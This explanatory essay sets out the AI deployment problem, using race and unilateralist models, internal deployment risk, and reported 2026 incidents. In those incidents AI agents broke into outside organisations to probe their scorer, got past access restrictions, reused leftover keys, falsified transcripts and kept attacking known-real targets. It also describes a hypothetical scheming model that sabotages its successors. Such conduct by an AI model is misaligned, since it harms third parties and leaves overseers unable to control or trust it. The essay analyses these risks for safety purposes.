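# The AI deployment problem: keeping irrecoverably dangerous systems from being deployed, and the dispute over pivotal acts

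## What is the deployment problem, and how does it differ from the alignment problem?

The AI deployment problem is the question of when to build and use powerful artificial intelligence, and how to keep anyone from deploying a system whose harm people could not stop or reverse. It is a problem of strategy and politics. Researchers usually discuss it alongside the alignment problem, which is technical. The two are easy to confuse because failing at either could lead to the same catastrophe.

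Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line. A program adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the system's outputs score well, and whatever aims the system ends up with are a by-product. The alignment problem is the technical problem of building a powerful AI system that pursues what its developers intend and not dangerous aims of its own. The French AI safety centre CeSIA's textbook uses the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, "building machines which faithfully try to do what we want them to do", and adds that the machines must keep doing so as they become more capable. A system with aims its developers did not intend and would not accept is misaligned. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) argues that AI systems which surpass people at a wide range of important tasks will probably be misaligned unless developers make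 a substantial effort to prevent it.

Everyone in this debate would tolerate some risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its most pessimistic writers, says in *AGI Ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that he would accept a powerful system that completes one decisive engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks developers are not on course to achieve even that.

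The systems at issue are mostly examples of transformative AI, meaning AI able to automate most of the work that advances science and technology. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), published by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, notes continuing debate over what the term covers. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) instead dates its arrival to when a system can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Under either definition, such a system could produce new weapons, new defences and better AI faster than institutions are used to responding, so there might be no second chance after a mistake.

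### The developer's version and the world's version

The name "AI deployment problem" appeared in February 2022 in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*. Holden Karnofsky (2022) wrote there that he and Luke Muehlhauser, his colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sometimes used it for the question of how and when any company or government close to building transformative AI should deploy it, given that the developer does not know how safe its own system is or how close others are to deploying theirs.

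*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, December 2022) gives the best-known image of the developer's version of the problem. Each runner wants to be ahead of the others, but anyone who moves too fast may step on a mine, and a single mine is big enough to endanger all the runners. A developer that hurries may cause a catastrophe itself, but if it holds back, it may only be waiting for somebody less careful to cause one. Whether to deploy, wait or stop is a decision for one actor, and it has an answer at any given moment, even if the answer is hard to find.

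The world's version of the problem is to ensure that nobody, anywhere, ever deploys an irrecoverably dangerous system, rather than to decide what one particular developer should do. This is difficult because every developer has to avoid deploying one, and small risks add up. As an invented example, suppose that twenty developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance per year of deploying such a system. Each might call its own risk tolerable, but the chance that at least one of them does so is 33 per cent in the first year and about 98 per cent over ten years. Halving every developer's risk lowers the ten-year figure only to about 87 per cent.

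Writers on AI strategy use the term "acute risk period" for the time during which some actor could still build and deploy an AI system that causes an irrecoverable catastrophe. Small yearly risks add up for as long as this period lasts, so solving the world's version of the deployment problem requires ending the period, or at least pushing the yearly risk steadily towards zero.

A company can solve its own version of the problem while the world's version remains unsolved. It may correctly decide to wait, for example, and a rival may then deploy a disastrous system the following month. Conversely, if governments enforced a ban on dangerous projects, a developer might never face Karnofsky's dilemma, because the law would have settled it.

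It is harder to tell who first stated the world's version of the problem, but much of it is already in Karnofsky's December essay. After discussing the choice between racing and waiting, he considers a developer whose systems are powerful and safe, and asks what to do about other people who are still building dangerous ones. He hopes that careful actors will together be able to "contain" the careless, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. So the world may still solve its version of the problem after a misaligned system gets out somewhere, provided that others can limit the damage.

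Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) does not use the phrase "deployment problem", but a footnote explains that its scale concerns technical alignment and "not how difficult AI existential safety is overall". (Existential safety means safety from human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.) In *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), Martin describes a separate "AI deployment problem", which is whether people actually use aligned systems to reduce the risk from misused or unaligned ones. He holds that existential safety requires solving both problems. The two posts are now in a sequence titled *The AI Alignment and Deployment Problems*.

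Martin's wording is narrower than the world's version because it covers only the use of protective AI. A treaty that kept everyone from building dangerous systems would also meet the world's need without protective AI. The name therefore comes from Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, and the division into two problems comes from Karnofsky, whose December essay opens by setting a broader political and strategic problem beside the technical problem of alignment. Martin later stated that existential safety depends on solving both. The absolute requirement that nobody ever deploy an irrecoverably dangerous system generalises what Karnofsky and Martin wrote.

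### Four combinations

If the problems really are distinct, it should be possible to solve either one without the other. Crossing them gives four cases.

| | Nobody deploys an irrecoverably dangerous system | Somebody does |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment methods exist** | People have powerful AI that does what they intend. Lesser misuse and struggles over power remain. | A developer skips the methods or applies them badly, or someone gives an obedient system a catastrophic goal. |
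| **No alignment methods exist** | The world goes without the most capable systems, or keeps them locked away, for as long as the restraint holds. | Whoever deploys first causes the catastrophe, careful or not. |

The bottom-right cell is the case most people have in mind when they worry about AI takeover. Martin, Bullock and Katzke describe progress under very hard alignment as a "suicide race" because it makes no difference who wins. This case depends on powerful systems being dangerous unless somebody works to make them safe. If they behaved well by default, which is the easiest level on Martin's scale, ordinary training would itself be the alignment method and the whole bottom row would be empty.

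Survival without alignment, at the bottom left, is at least conceivable. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people could avoid a takeover by never building superintelligent AI, or by building it and keeping it in a secure box that nobody interacts with. They would then forgo most of its benefits. Carlsmith doesn't count this as solving alignment, which he defines as requiring both safety and access to the main benefits. The arrangement may also be fragile. Martin, Bullock and Katzke observe that if chips keep improving during a halt to frontier research, lifting the halt could cause a sudden jump in capability.

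The deployment problem has its own name because of the case in the top right, where somebody knows how to build the system safely but somebody else builds it unsafely. Karnofsky imagines a fairly lucky world in which a safe system takes about 10 per cent more effort than an equally powerful dangerous one. This extra effort or delay is called the alignment tax. He still finds that world nerve-racking, because so many developers could try to build the system and any of them might skip the extra work. He also expects the evidence to be ambiguous, since training a system not to behave dangerously may teach it to hide the behaviour until people can no longer stop it. A developer could therefore skip the more demanding methods without being reckless, sincerely believing that the easier ones had worked.

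An irrecoverably dangerous system can be deployed even if alignment works perfectly. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world in which AI systems that obey their owners, and can improve themselves, spread to more and more people. Sooner or later, on this account, an owner tells one of them to hide, improve itself and take over, and it does what the owner intends. So aligned systems can be irrecoverably dangerous too, and a world that had stopped every misaligned system would still have to worry about who controlled the others. Karnofsky also thinks that once misaligned AI is no longer a serious threat, the main risks will come from people misusing systems that behave as intended.

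At the top left, much can still go wrong, but people are in a position to deal with it. There is sharp disagreement about how to get there. One influential proposal was a pivotal act, a single decisive step that ends the acute risk period. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch wants an equally large change of course but objects to a single actor bringing it about.

### Stopping misaligned systems, and keeping AI aligned

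Reaching the left-hand column and staying there while powerful AI is in use requires two different kinds of success. People have to stop misaligned systems wherever anyone builds them, and keep AI aligned as it surpasses human ability.

A company whose alignment methods hold at every level of capability could build ever stronger systems without losing control of them. But those methods would not give it authority over a competitor in another country, or a way of knowing what that competitor is training. The competitor might decline the methods even if the company offered them for free. The company's strong systems could perhaps help contain weaker dangerous ones, but somebody would have to use them for that, and the attempt could fail if attack is much easier than defence.

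In the reverse case, an international agency detects and shuts down every unauthorised project, using AI monitors that are reliably aligned at their present level of capability. To keep up with better-hidden projects, the agency trains stronger monitors. If the old alignment methods fail on the new generation, the agency will itself have a misaligned system that already has access to data centres around the world, despite its perfect enforcement against outsiders.

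CeSIA's definition of alignment includes keeping AI aligned beyond human level, but this is also part of the deployment problem. With each new generation of systems, somebody has to decide whether the methods that worked on the last one are still good enough, and they have to do so with competitors close behind.

Researchers disagree about how long the methods must keep working. In *Ten Levels*, Martin distinguishes two standards. Under the stricter one, a technique is sufficient only if it works on systems of any level of intelligence. Under the looser one, it only has to align systems capable enough to reduce the overall danger from unaligned AI. He cites the alignment researcher Jan Leike and colleagues, who know of no technique that scales indefinitely but think one good enough to automate alignment research would suffice. If they are right, the early methods only have to work until AI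 systems have helped find better ones, though each switch to a new method still has to succeed.

### How sharp is the line?

Karnofsky dislikes talk of "solving" "the" alignment problem. He pictures a developer doing as much as it can to make catastrophe unlikely for specific systems in specific settings, then using those systems to improve the measures for their successors. There would be many alignment problems, for systems of different capability, and the world would not move from the bottom row of the table to the top at any single moment. Carlsmith raises a similar doubt in the subtitle of a later essay on the subject, "Handle it? Solve it forever?" In practice, a developer has a degree of confidence about one system in one use. Whether that is enough depends on the stakes and on what others are about to do, so the developer again faces its version of the deployment problem.

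The definitions also depend on each other. In *How difficult is AI Alignment?* Martin defines the alignment problem as aligning systems powerful enough that people can be confident the systems will be able to reduce the risks from misused or unaligned AI. How much alignment is enough therefore depends on what the world needs the system to do. His examples of useful tasks range from making a computer system secure against attackers to managing a large part of the economy and the military, and a method adequate for the first could be hopeless for the second.

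The alignment problem affects the deployment problem most directly through the extra money and effort needed to make a system safe. The less that is needed, the fewer developers have a reason to build an unsafe system, and if none were needed, only ignorant or malicious developers would still build one. Martin, Bullock and Katzke choose between strategies largely by how hard alignment is. They favour regulated, co-operative development if alignment is easy and transformative AI is far off, and a global moratorium if alignment is very hard and time is short. They also expect hard alignment to favour attackers, because defenders could not rely on their own AI. These are judgements, unsupported by measurements. On their analysis, easier alignment would reduce the deployment problem but not remove it, because someone might still deploy an unaligned system even if alignment were solvable. This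 is partly why they see a case for a moratorium even with easier alignment, if transformative AI arrives extremely soon.

Progress on alignment can make deployment more dangerous for a while. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this a "dangerous valley". An obviously unsafe system stays in the laboratory because releasing it would hurt the developer. If its alignment improves somewhat, releasing it becomes worthwhile for the developer, who collects the profit while much of the remaining risk falls on everyone else. Release becomes good for society as well only after further improvement. Whether an advance in alignment helps therefore depends on how much risk a developer is willing to impose on other people, which is up to its owners, its customers and the law.

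## When is an AI system deployed, and when is it too late to undo it?

The deployment problem concerns what an AI system can do to the world, so it needs a broader definition of deployment than the ordinary one, which is releasing a system to customers. Before its release, a system may already be writing its developer's software, and someone could steal a copy of it.

The most familiar form of deployment is paid access to a model that runs on the developer's servers. The customer sends a request over the internet, and only the answer comes back. Before that, the developer's own staff have often used the system for months, which is called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it.

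A system can also spread through its weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. If the developer publishes them, the system becomes an open-weight model, which anyone can run and modify on their own hardware. If somebody steals them, the thief can do the same in secret. Finally, a system may act on other people's computers while its developer is still training or testing it, even though nobody has decided to deploy it. This is a particular risk with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser.

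| Form of deployment | Can somebody still switch off every copy? | Can people reverse the effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid access through the developer's servers | Yes. The developer holds the copies and can withdraw them. | Partly. Customers keep the answers, code and designs they already have. |
| Internal deployment | Yes, if staff control the machines and know where every copy is running. | Often, but it is hard if the system has helped to build its successors. |
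| Published weights | No. Anyone may have a copy. | People can repair particular harms, but users can go on causing new ones. |
| Stolen weights | No, unless somebody finds the thief and every copy. | As with published weights, except that victims may not know which model harmed them. |
| Agents that reach outside systems during training or testing | Yes, if the model stays on the developer's machines. No, if it has copied itself elsewhere. | Usually. Owners can change passwords and rebuild servers, but cannot retrieve copied data. |

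A model can be dangerous even when nobody is using it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares how easily a developer can reverse public release, internal use and training. Withdrawing a model from public access ends the risk from outside users, and stopping internal use ends the risk from staff. Stopping a training run does not remove the risk that somebody steals the weights it has already produced. METR therefore regards training as much less reversible than either kind of use. A developer could delete the weights, but it has a strong reason to keep them after paying to train them.

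A deployment is irrecoverable if people can no longer stop or reverse its effects. Neither column of the table is enough to determine this alone. Nobody can recall the published weights of a weak model, but police, doctors and security staff may be able to cope with the worst that its users do. If a system helped somebody release an engineered virus, the epidemic would continue even if the developer switched off every copy of the system an hour later. Scale also matters. A leaked medical record stays leaked, but society can compensate the patient and tighten its rules. The deployment problem concerns effects so large that no one is left who can repair the damage.

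Time matters too, because an off switch is useful only if somebody notices the need for it early enough.

### Why internal deployment worries some people most

Internal deployment looks like one of the safer kinds of deployment in the table. How much it matters depends largely on whether AI will soon do much of the work of AI research. Someone who doubts that it will can think of internal deployment as employees trying out an unfinished product on machines their employer controls, which sounds safer than releasing it to millions of people.

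Stix and colleagues instead expect a company to give its best system part of the work of building the next one, such as preparing data, writing training code and running experiments. The next system would be better at this work, so the company would give it more, and people would check a smaller share of what it does. The system would need computing power and access to the company's code. It might also get permission to alter its own training, or the monitoring meant to catch it misbehaving.

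Suppose one generation in this loop is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. It could sabotage safety research or tamper with its successors, and switching it off would leave those successors running. The decisive mistake might then happen before anyone outside the company had heard of the system. This scenario is hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that very little public information exists about how companies use their systems internally.

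They also give reasons to expect weaker safeguards inside a company than outside it. Safeguards often make a system less capable, and a public failure damages a company's reputation more than an internal one. Internal use can last a long time. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and kept a voice-generating system called Voice Engine internal for over a year. OpenAI used some of the Voice Engine period for safety research, so a long wait isn't necessarily a bad sign. But competition could also lead companies to keep their strongest systems to themselves, for example to deny rivals the use of them.

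According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), current rules require little disclosure about internal development and use, and most duties begin when a developer releases a system. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and concluded that "deploy" could usually be read to cover more than public or commercial release. A regulator willing to argue for that reading in court could use it only against internal systems it already knew about.

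### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack software, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

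OpenAI brought in three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the automatic scorer worked. The break-in did not improve their scores, because they were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not contain.

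The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop them. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI says in its technical report that a security alert on 27 June led responders to the test, but on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, the company blocked some of the agents' routes and resumed testing. The intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

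Cleaning up took longer. OpenAI had shut down the known copies of the model's family by 23 July, then found another copy and shut it down on 29 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Shutting down the first model would not have removed the keys. OpenAI had to rebuild a computing cluster and delayed some of its training. The outside inquiry alone used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credit.

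OpenAI supplied the dates of detection and clean-up. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises and did not examine its response. They had to delegate much of their reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, which makes it harder to establish what needs reversing.

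OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July, about three months later. A misconfiguration had given the models internet access, but Anthropic had told them they had none, so they mostly treated real targets as part of the exercise.

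In the most serious case, Claude gained access to several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, it published malicious software that remained available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third case, Claude broke into a company's web application. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed anything.

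Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for much of what happened, but one of the three models carried on in all four of its runs after recognising that its target was real. The newest model stopped when it reached that conclusion. Anthropic warns against reading much into the difference, since nobody designed the incidents as a comparison.

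In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine on 18 June, as part of an internal evaluation that was not a hacking test. A statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, and the agent got round the restriction. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that it opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and took another 30 days to tell the Australian government, by email to a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

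The portal held no individual patient data, and the only non-public information the agent saw was aggregate statistics and internal file names. The political consequences were more serious. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* describes a government taskforce that will investigate the breach and consider whether anyone committed a crime.

All of these incidents were recoverable. OpenAI could lock the research model's weights in its own storage, and Anthropic reports that none of its models copied itself out. The affected organisations could change their passwords and repair their systems, even if they could not retrieve the data the agents had copied. However, the incidents were not recoverable because they were detected promptly. A system with similar access and a reason to hide would have had between nine days and three months to use that access.

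The incidents are also strong evidence that release is the wrong boundary. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released. OpenAI and Anthropic had also run their hacking tests without the protections they put on their public models, to measure the models' full capabilities. OpenAI believes that its public safeguards would have detected the attack as unsafe, and Anthropic believes that its own would have blocked what Claude did. In this respect the models were more dangerous before release than after it. Companies need such tests to decide what protections a public version should have, but they have to contain a system under test as carefully as one in use.

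### Are there irrecoverable deployments at all?

One could accept all of this and still doubt that any AI deployment is irrecoverable. Most technologies do harm gradually, and people correct the problems as they appear. Many software companies, for example, did as little about security as they could until a series of scandals forced them to improve, and new phones are now much harder to break into than old ones. AI might develop in the same way, with frequent, visible and mostly small failures that developers learn to fix.

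On this view, whether people can recover depends less on the system than on how quickly organisations repair weaknesses, how good the defenders' own AI is, and whether a person still checks the output before it takes effect. There would be no particular release after which it was too late. The 2 per cent yearly risk assumed in the earlier example of twenty developers would be far too high, and the idea of an acute risk period would make little sense.

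The events of 2026 fit this view fairly well. The failures were limited, one company's disclosure led another to find failures of its own, and both changed their procedures. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and learning from warning shots is how gradual correction is supposed to work. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, agrees that the attack was a major warning shot but thinks it might be the last one people get.

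Past incidents cannot settle the dispute, because people recovered from all those available for study. An irrecoverable deployment might leave nobody able to investigate it. Sceptics can reasonably reply that the same argument would justify believing in any unprecedented disaster. Their case is strong for systems like those of 2026, which people could still shut down and which mostly looked for test answers when outside human control. It is weaker for systems that can copy themselves, conceal what they are doing and outpace the people trying to repair the damage.

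Gradual harm can also become permanent, even if each deployment that led to it was recoverable when it was made. A government might hand one office's work after another to AI systems, each time with a workable plan for going back, until the staff who knew how to do the work had retired and switching the systems off would interrupt pension payments and power supplies.

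## Why is it not enough for one developer to solve alignment?

If one developer solves alignment and the others carry on as before, the world is only slightly safer. Suppose the earlier invented example had ten developers instead of twenty, each still with an independent 2 per cent risk of a catastrophic deployment each year. The chance that all ten avoid one in a given year is 0.98^10, or about 82 per cent, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 18 per cent in one year and 64 per cent over five. If one of the ten finds a perfect alignment method and keeps it to itself, the five-year figure falls only to 60 per cent.

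| Yearly risk of each developer | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at 2% | 18% | 64% |
| Nine at 2%, one at zero | 17% | 60% |
| Nine at 0.2%, one at 2% | 3.75% | 17% |
| Ten at 0.2% | 2% | 10% |

If nine of ten equally risky developers cut their yearly risk to a tenth and the last does not, the total is far lower, but more than half of what remains comes from that last developer. Persuading it to make the same cut would help about as much as removing all the remaining risk at the other nine.

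These invented figures assume independence, but real developers' risks would be connected. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar methods, so a hidden flaw could affect several at once. If all ten always failed together, the yearly total would be 2 per cent, the same as for a single developer. More plausibly, their risks all depend on how hard alignment is, which is uncertain. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that alignment is hard enough to give every developer a 20 per cent risk each year, and that otherwise there is no risk. Each developer's risk in the first year still averages 2 per cent, but the total for that year is only 9 per cent, and the cumulative total can never exceed 10 per cent, however many years pass.

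Treating the risks as independent can therefore greatly overstate the danger. But even without that assumption, one safe developer reduces the danger only slightly. If alignment turns out to be hard, the chance of a catastrophe in the first year is 89 per cent with ten ordinary developers, and 87 per cent if one of the ten is perfectly safe.

### Who would refuse to pay for safety?

A developer with a working alignment method can publish it, but its rivals still have to accept the alignment tax, which is the extra effort needed to make a system safe. At Karnofsky's figure of about 10 per cent more effort, the tax is small compared with the catastrophe it prevents, but a developer that considers the catastrophe a fantasy would see the extra work as wasted. A developer that takes the danger seriously may also refuse to do the work if it is a few weeks behind its rivals. Anyone who runs a stolen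 or published model can leave the safety work out.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, thinks the main difficulty is that too many AI companies do not believe in the risks or do not mind them. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he argues that these companies would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He rejects the idea that all AI companies would like to slow down and are hurrying only because the others are. He suspects that some people would accept a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world for a 10 per cent chance of building the most successful business in history.

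He therefore wants to make the tax so small that companies will accept it even if they don't share his fears. His view of the race suits his employer, Anthropic, which his wife co-founded. Still, a method with a smaller tax is easier to spread, whatever one thinks of Anthropic's part in the race.

Extra work on safety need not cause a proportional delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that divide their computing power between customers, research on stronger systems and research on safety. With the paper's illustrative numbers, halving the share for stronger systems delays the finish only from 18 months to about 22, because the company's stock of computers keeps growing. By the same formula, cutting that share by a tenth adds less than three weeks. A company might refuse even this if three weeks could decide who finishes first.

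### A race between teams that could all be safe

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this temptation in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its system first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its system has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

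A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the model, every team could choose total safety, so in effect they have all solved alignment before the race begins. The model shows how much safety they would choose.

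Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01 divided by µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth e times its safety level. The price is an extra 1 per cent risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, and with n equally placed teams these cases have a probability of 1/n. Each team keeps cutting its safety until the gain no longer exceeds the price, which happens when

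safety = µ ÷ (e × n),

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Setting µ at 2 in their formulas gives the following chances of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
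|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams increase the danger because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its victory risky. But if teams know only their own capability and µ is high, extra teams can reduce the risk by making a weak, desperate team less likely to win. Hostility also increases the danger, because it makes defeat more painful. That could matter most between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

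A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest always wins, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between the teams. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, for example, the safety level is 0.3 and the winner runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. So a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows, even though it knows how to be completely safe.

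These results depend heavily on how much speed a team gains by skimping on safety. If µ is high enough, skill matters so much more than haste that teams in the first column of the table choose total safety. The model also assumes that the first system decides the outcome, so nobody gains from coming second with a better one. It further assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous their own choices are and that they choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that such a static race leaves out what companies might do if they could watch and respond to each other.

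The model is too optimistic in allowing only the winner to cause a disaster, since in reality other developers could cause one too. In Gan's model, each company chooses how fast to go, and a catastrophe at any of the leading companies ruins all of them. Three racing companies get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, while a common rule chosen for their joint benefit would extend it to 69 months. The chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent in the race and about 4 per cent under the common rule. Gan assumes the 75 per cent figure, taking it from another group's scenario, so only the comparison is informative. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under the common rule.

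### The most optimistic judge decides

A catastrophe could happen without greed or rivalry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. Each person independently estimates the value of an action, and may honestly estimate too high or too low. Even if the average estimate is about right, the action goes ahead if one person overestimates its value enough to act.

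Suppose deploying a certain system would be harmful, with a true value of −1. Each developer's estimate is off by an independent random amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each deploys if its estimate is above zero. A single developer would wrongly deploy 16 per cent of the time. With four developers, the chance that at least one does so is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent, even though none of them is reckless and most judge the system correctly.

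Bostrom and colleagues give the example of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin decided that a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two. They multiplied into a plague that destroyed large areas of crops.

A developer that understands this problem should require more than a favourable estimate before acting. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' worked cases, where good and bad actions are equally likely beforehand, each of four people should act only if their own estimate is above 1. More generally, Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be more willing to go along with the group. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that even they concede that history does not clearly support such a rule. Lone dissenters have often been right, but the case for waiting is stronger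 when nobody can undo a mistake, because developers who hold back a good system this year can still release it next year.

The assumption of independent errors is also questionable. Developers share evidence and talk to one another, which should bring their estimates closer together and weaken the curse. But people who think powerful AI is too dangerous to build are unlikely to found companies to build it, so the developers may all start out too optimistic.

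### When partial progress makes things worse

A developer that has only partly solved alignment may increase the total risk. One reason is the "dangerous valley" described earlier, in which an improved system becomes profitable to release before it becomes safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion, while a catastrophe would wipe out the company, worth $100 billion, and cost other people $10 trillion. On average, the company gains from releasing the system at any risk below about 9 per cent. If it also counted other people's losses, but not the benefits to customers, it would insist on a risk below about 0.1 per cent.

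Now a new alignment method cuts the risk that a release ends in catastrophe from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, so the company releases a system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory. If nine rivals with similar systems do the same, the chance that at least one of the ten releases ends in catastrophe is 40 per cent. The world is in more danger than before, even though all ten systems are better aligned, because without the method the companies would not have released them.

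*Safeguarding the Safeguards* also describes a "false sense of security", which could lead a developer into the valley by mistake. Alignment work may make a system look safer than it is. In one experiment, a robot that was meant to grasp an object instead held its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. Methods that work well on current systems may also fail on stronger ones, after governments have concluded from the early success that new rules are unnecessary. The paper suggests that it may therefore have been good for the world that Microsoft did not use existing methods to make its Bing chatbot less blatantly misaligned. The chatbot's behaviour alerted many people to the problem and did little harm.

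Other people can also reuse a developer's safety techniques for their own purposes. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. Paul Christiano began developing the method in the mid-2010s as a way of aligning AI. It made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped to set off the present AI race. Military and intelligence agencies can adapt the same techniques to build systems that obey them and refuse far fewer requests.

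A version of this happened inside OpenAI. The company first used human feedback to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible, and only later to make it refuse harmful requests. When a tester of the earlier version pretended to be an opponent of AI, the model did what the user wanted and suggested assassinating leaders in the field, whom it named.

Nielsen concludes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he hopes he is wrong. He probably overstates how much they contributed to the race. A company selling a chatbot has good reasons to stop it insulting customers, and would probably have found a way without their help. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* raises several of the same concerns but still regards alignment work as extremely valuable. It advises governments and charities to favour work that reduces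 the largest risks without making AI much more useful, since companies will pay for usefulness anyway. That seems a better response than giving up on alignment, but it does not remove the problem, because the same technique often both reduces risk and makes AI more useful.

### How long does a lead last?

A careful developer can influence what happens only while it is ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. Delaying a two-year project by 10 per cent for safety would take about 2.4 months, more than half of such a lead. People who would never do the extra work that alignment requires may therefore soon have a system similar to the careful developer's. According to Nielsen, the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made one open-weight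 model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

The average lag is only a rough guide to how long a developer's lead will last. Outsiders can compare only the models they can test, so a company with a stronger unreleased system has a longer lead than they can measure. A competitor's model may also match a dangerous model's overall test scores but lack the ability that makes the other dangerous. But if someone stole the leader's weights, the lead could end overnight.

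Gan argues for letting rivals catch up. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so none would have a reason to race. In Gan's model, they all slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, leave out some research and also reach foreign rivals. The model covers only the danger of leading companies losing control of their systems, so the result does not apply to someone who downloads an AI model and removes its safeguards.

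### Few companies, and a shared interest in survival

Ten may be too high an estimate of the number of developers, because frontier systems require so much computing power that few companies can afford to build them. Gan's scenario has only three. If each of the three has the same independent 2 per cent risk per year, the combined risk is 6 per cent a year and 26 per cent over five years. That is still far too high, but three companies can watch each other much more easily than ten can.

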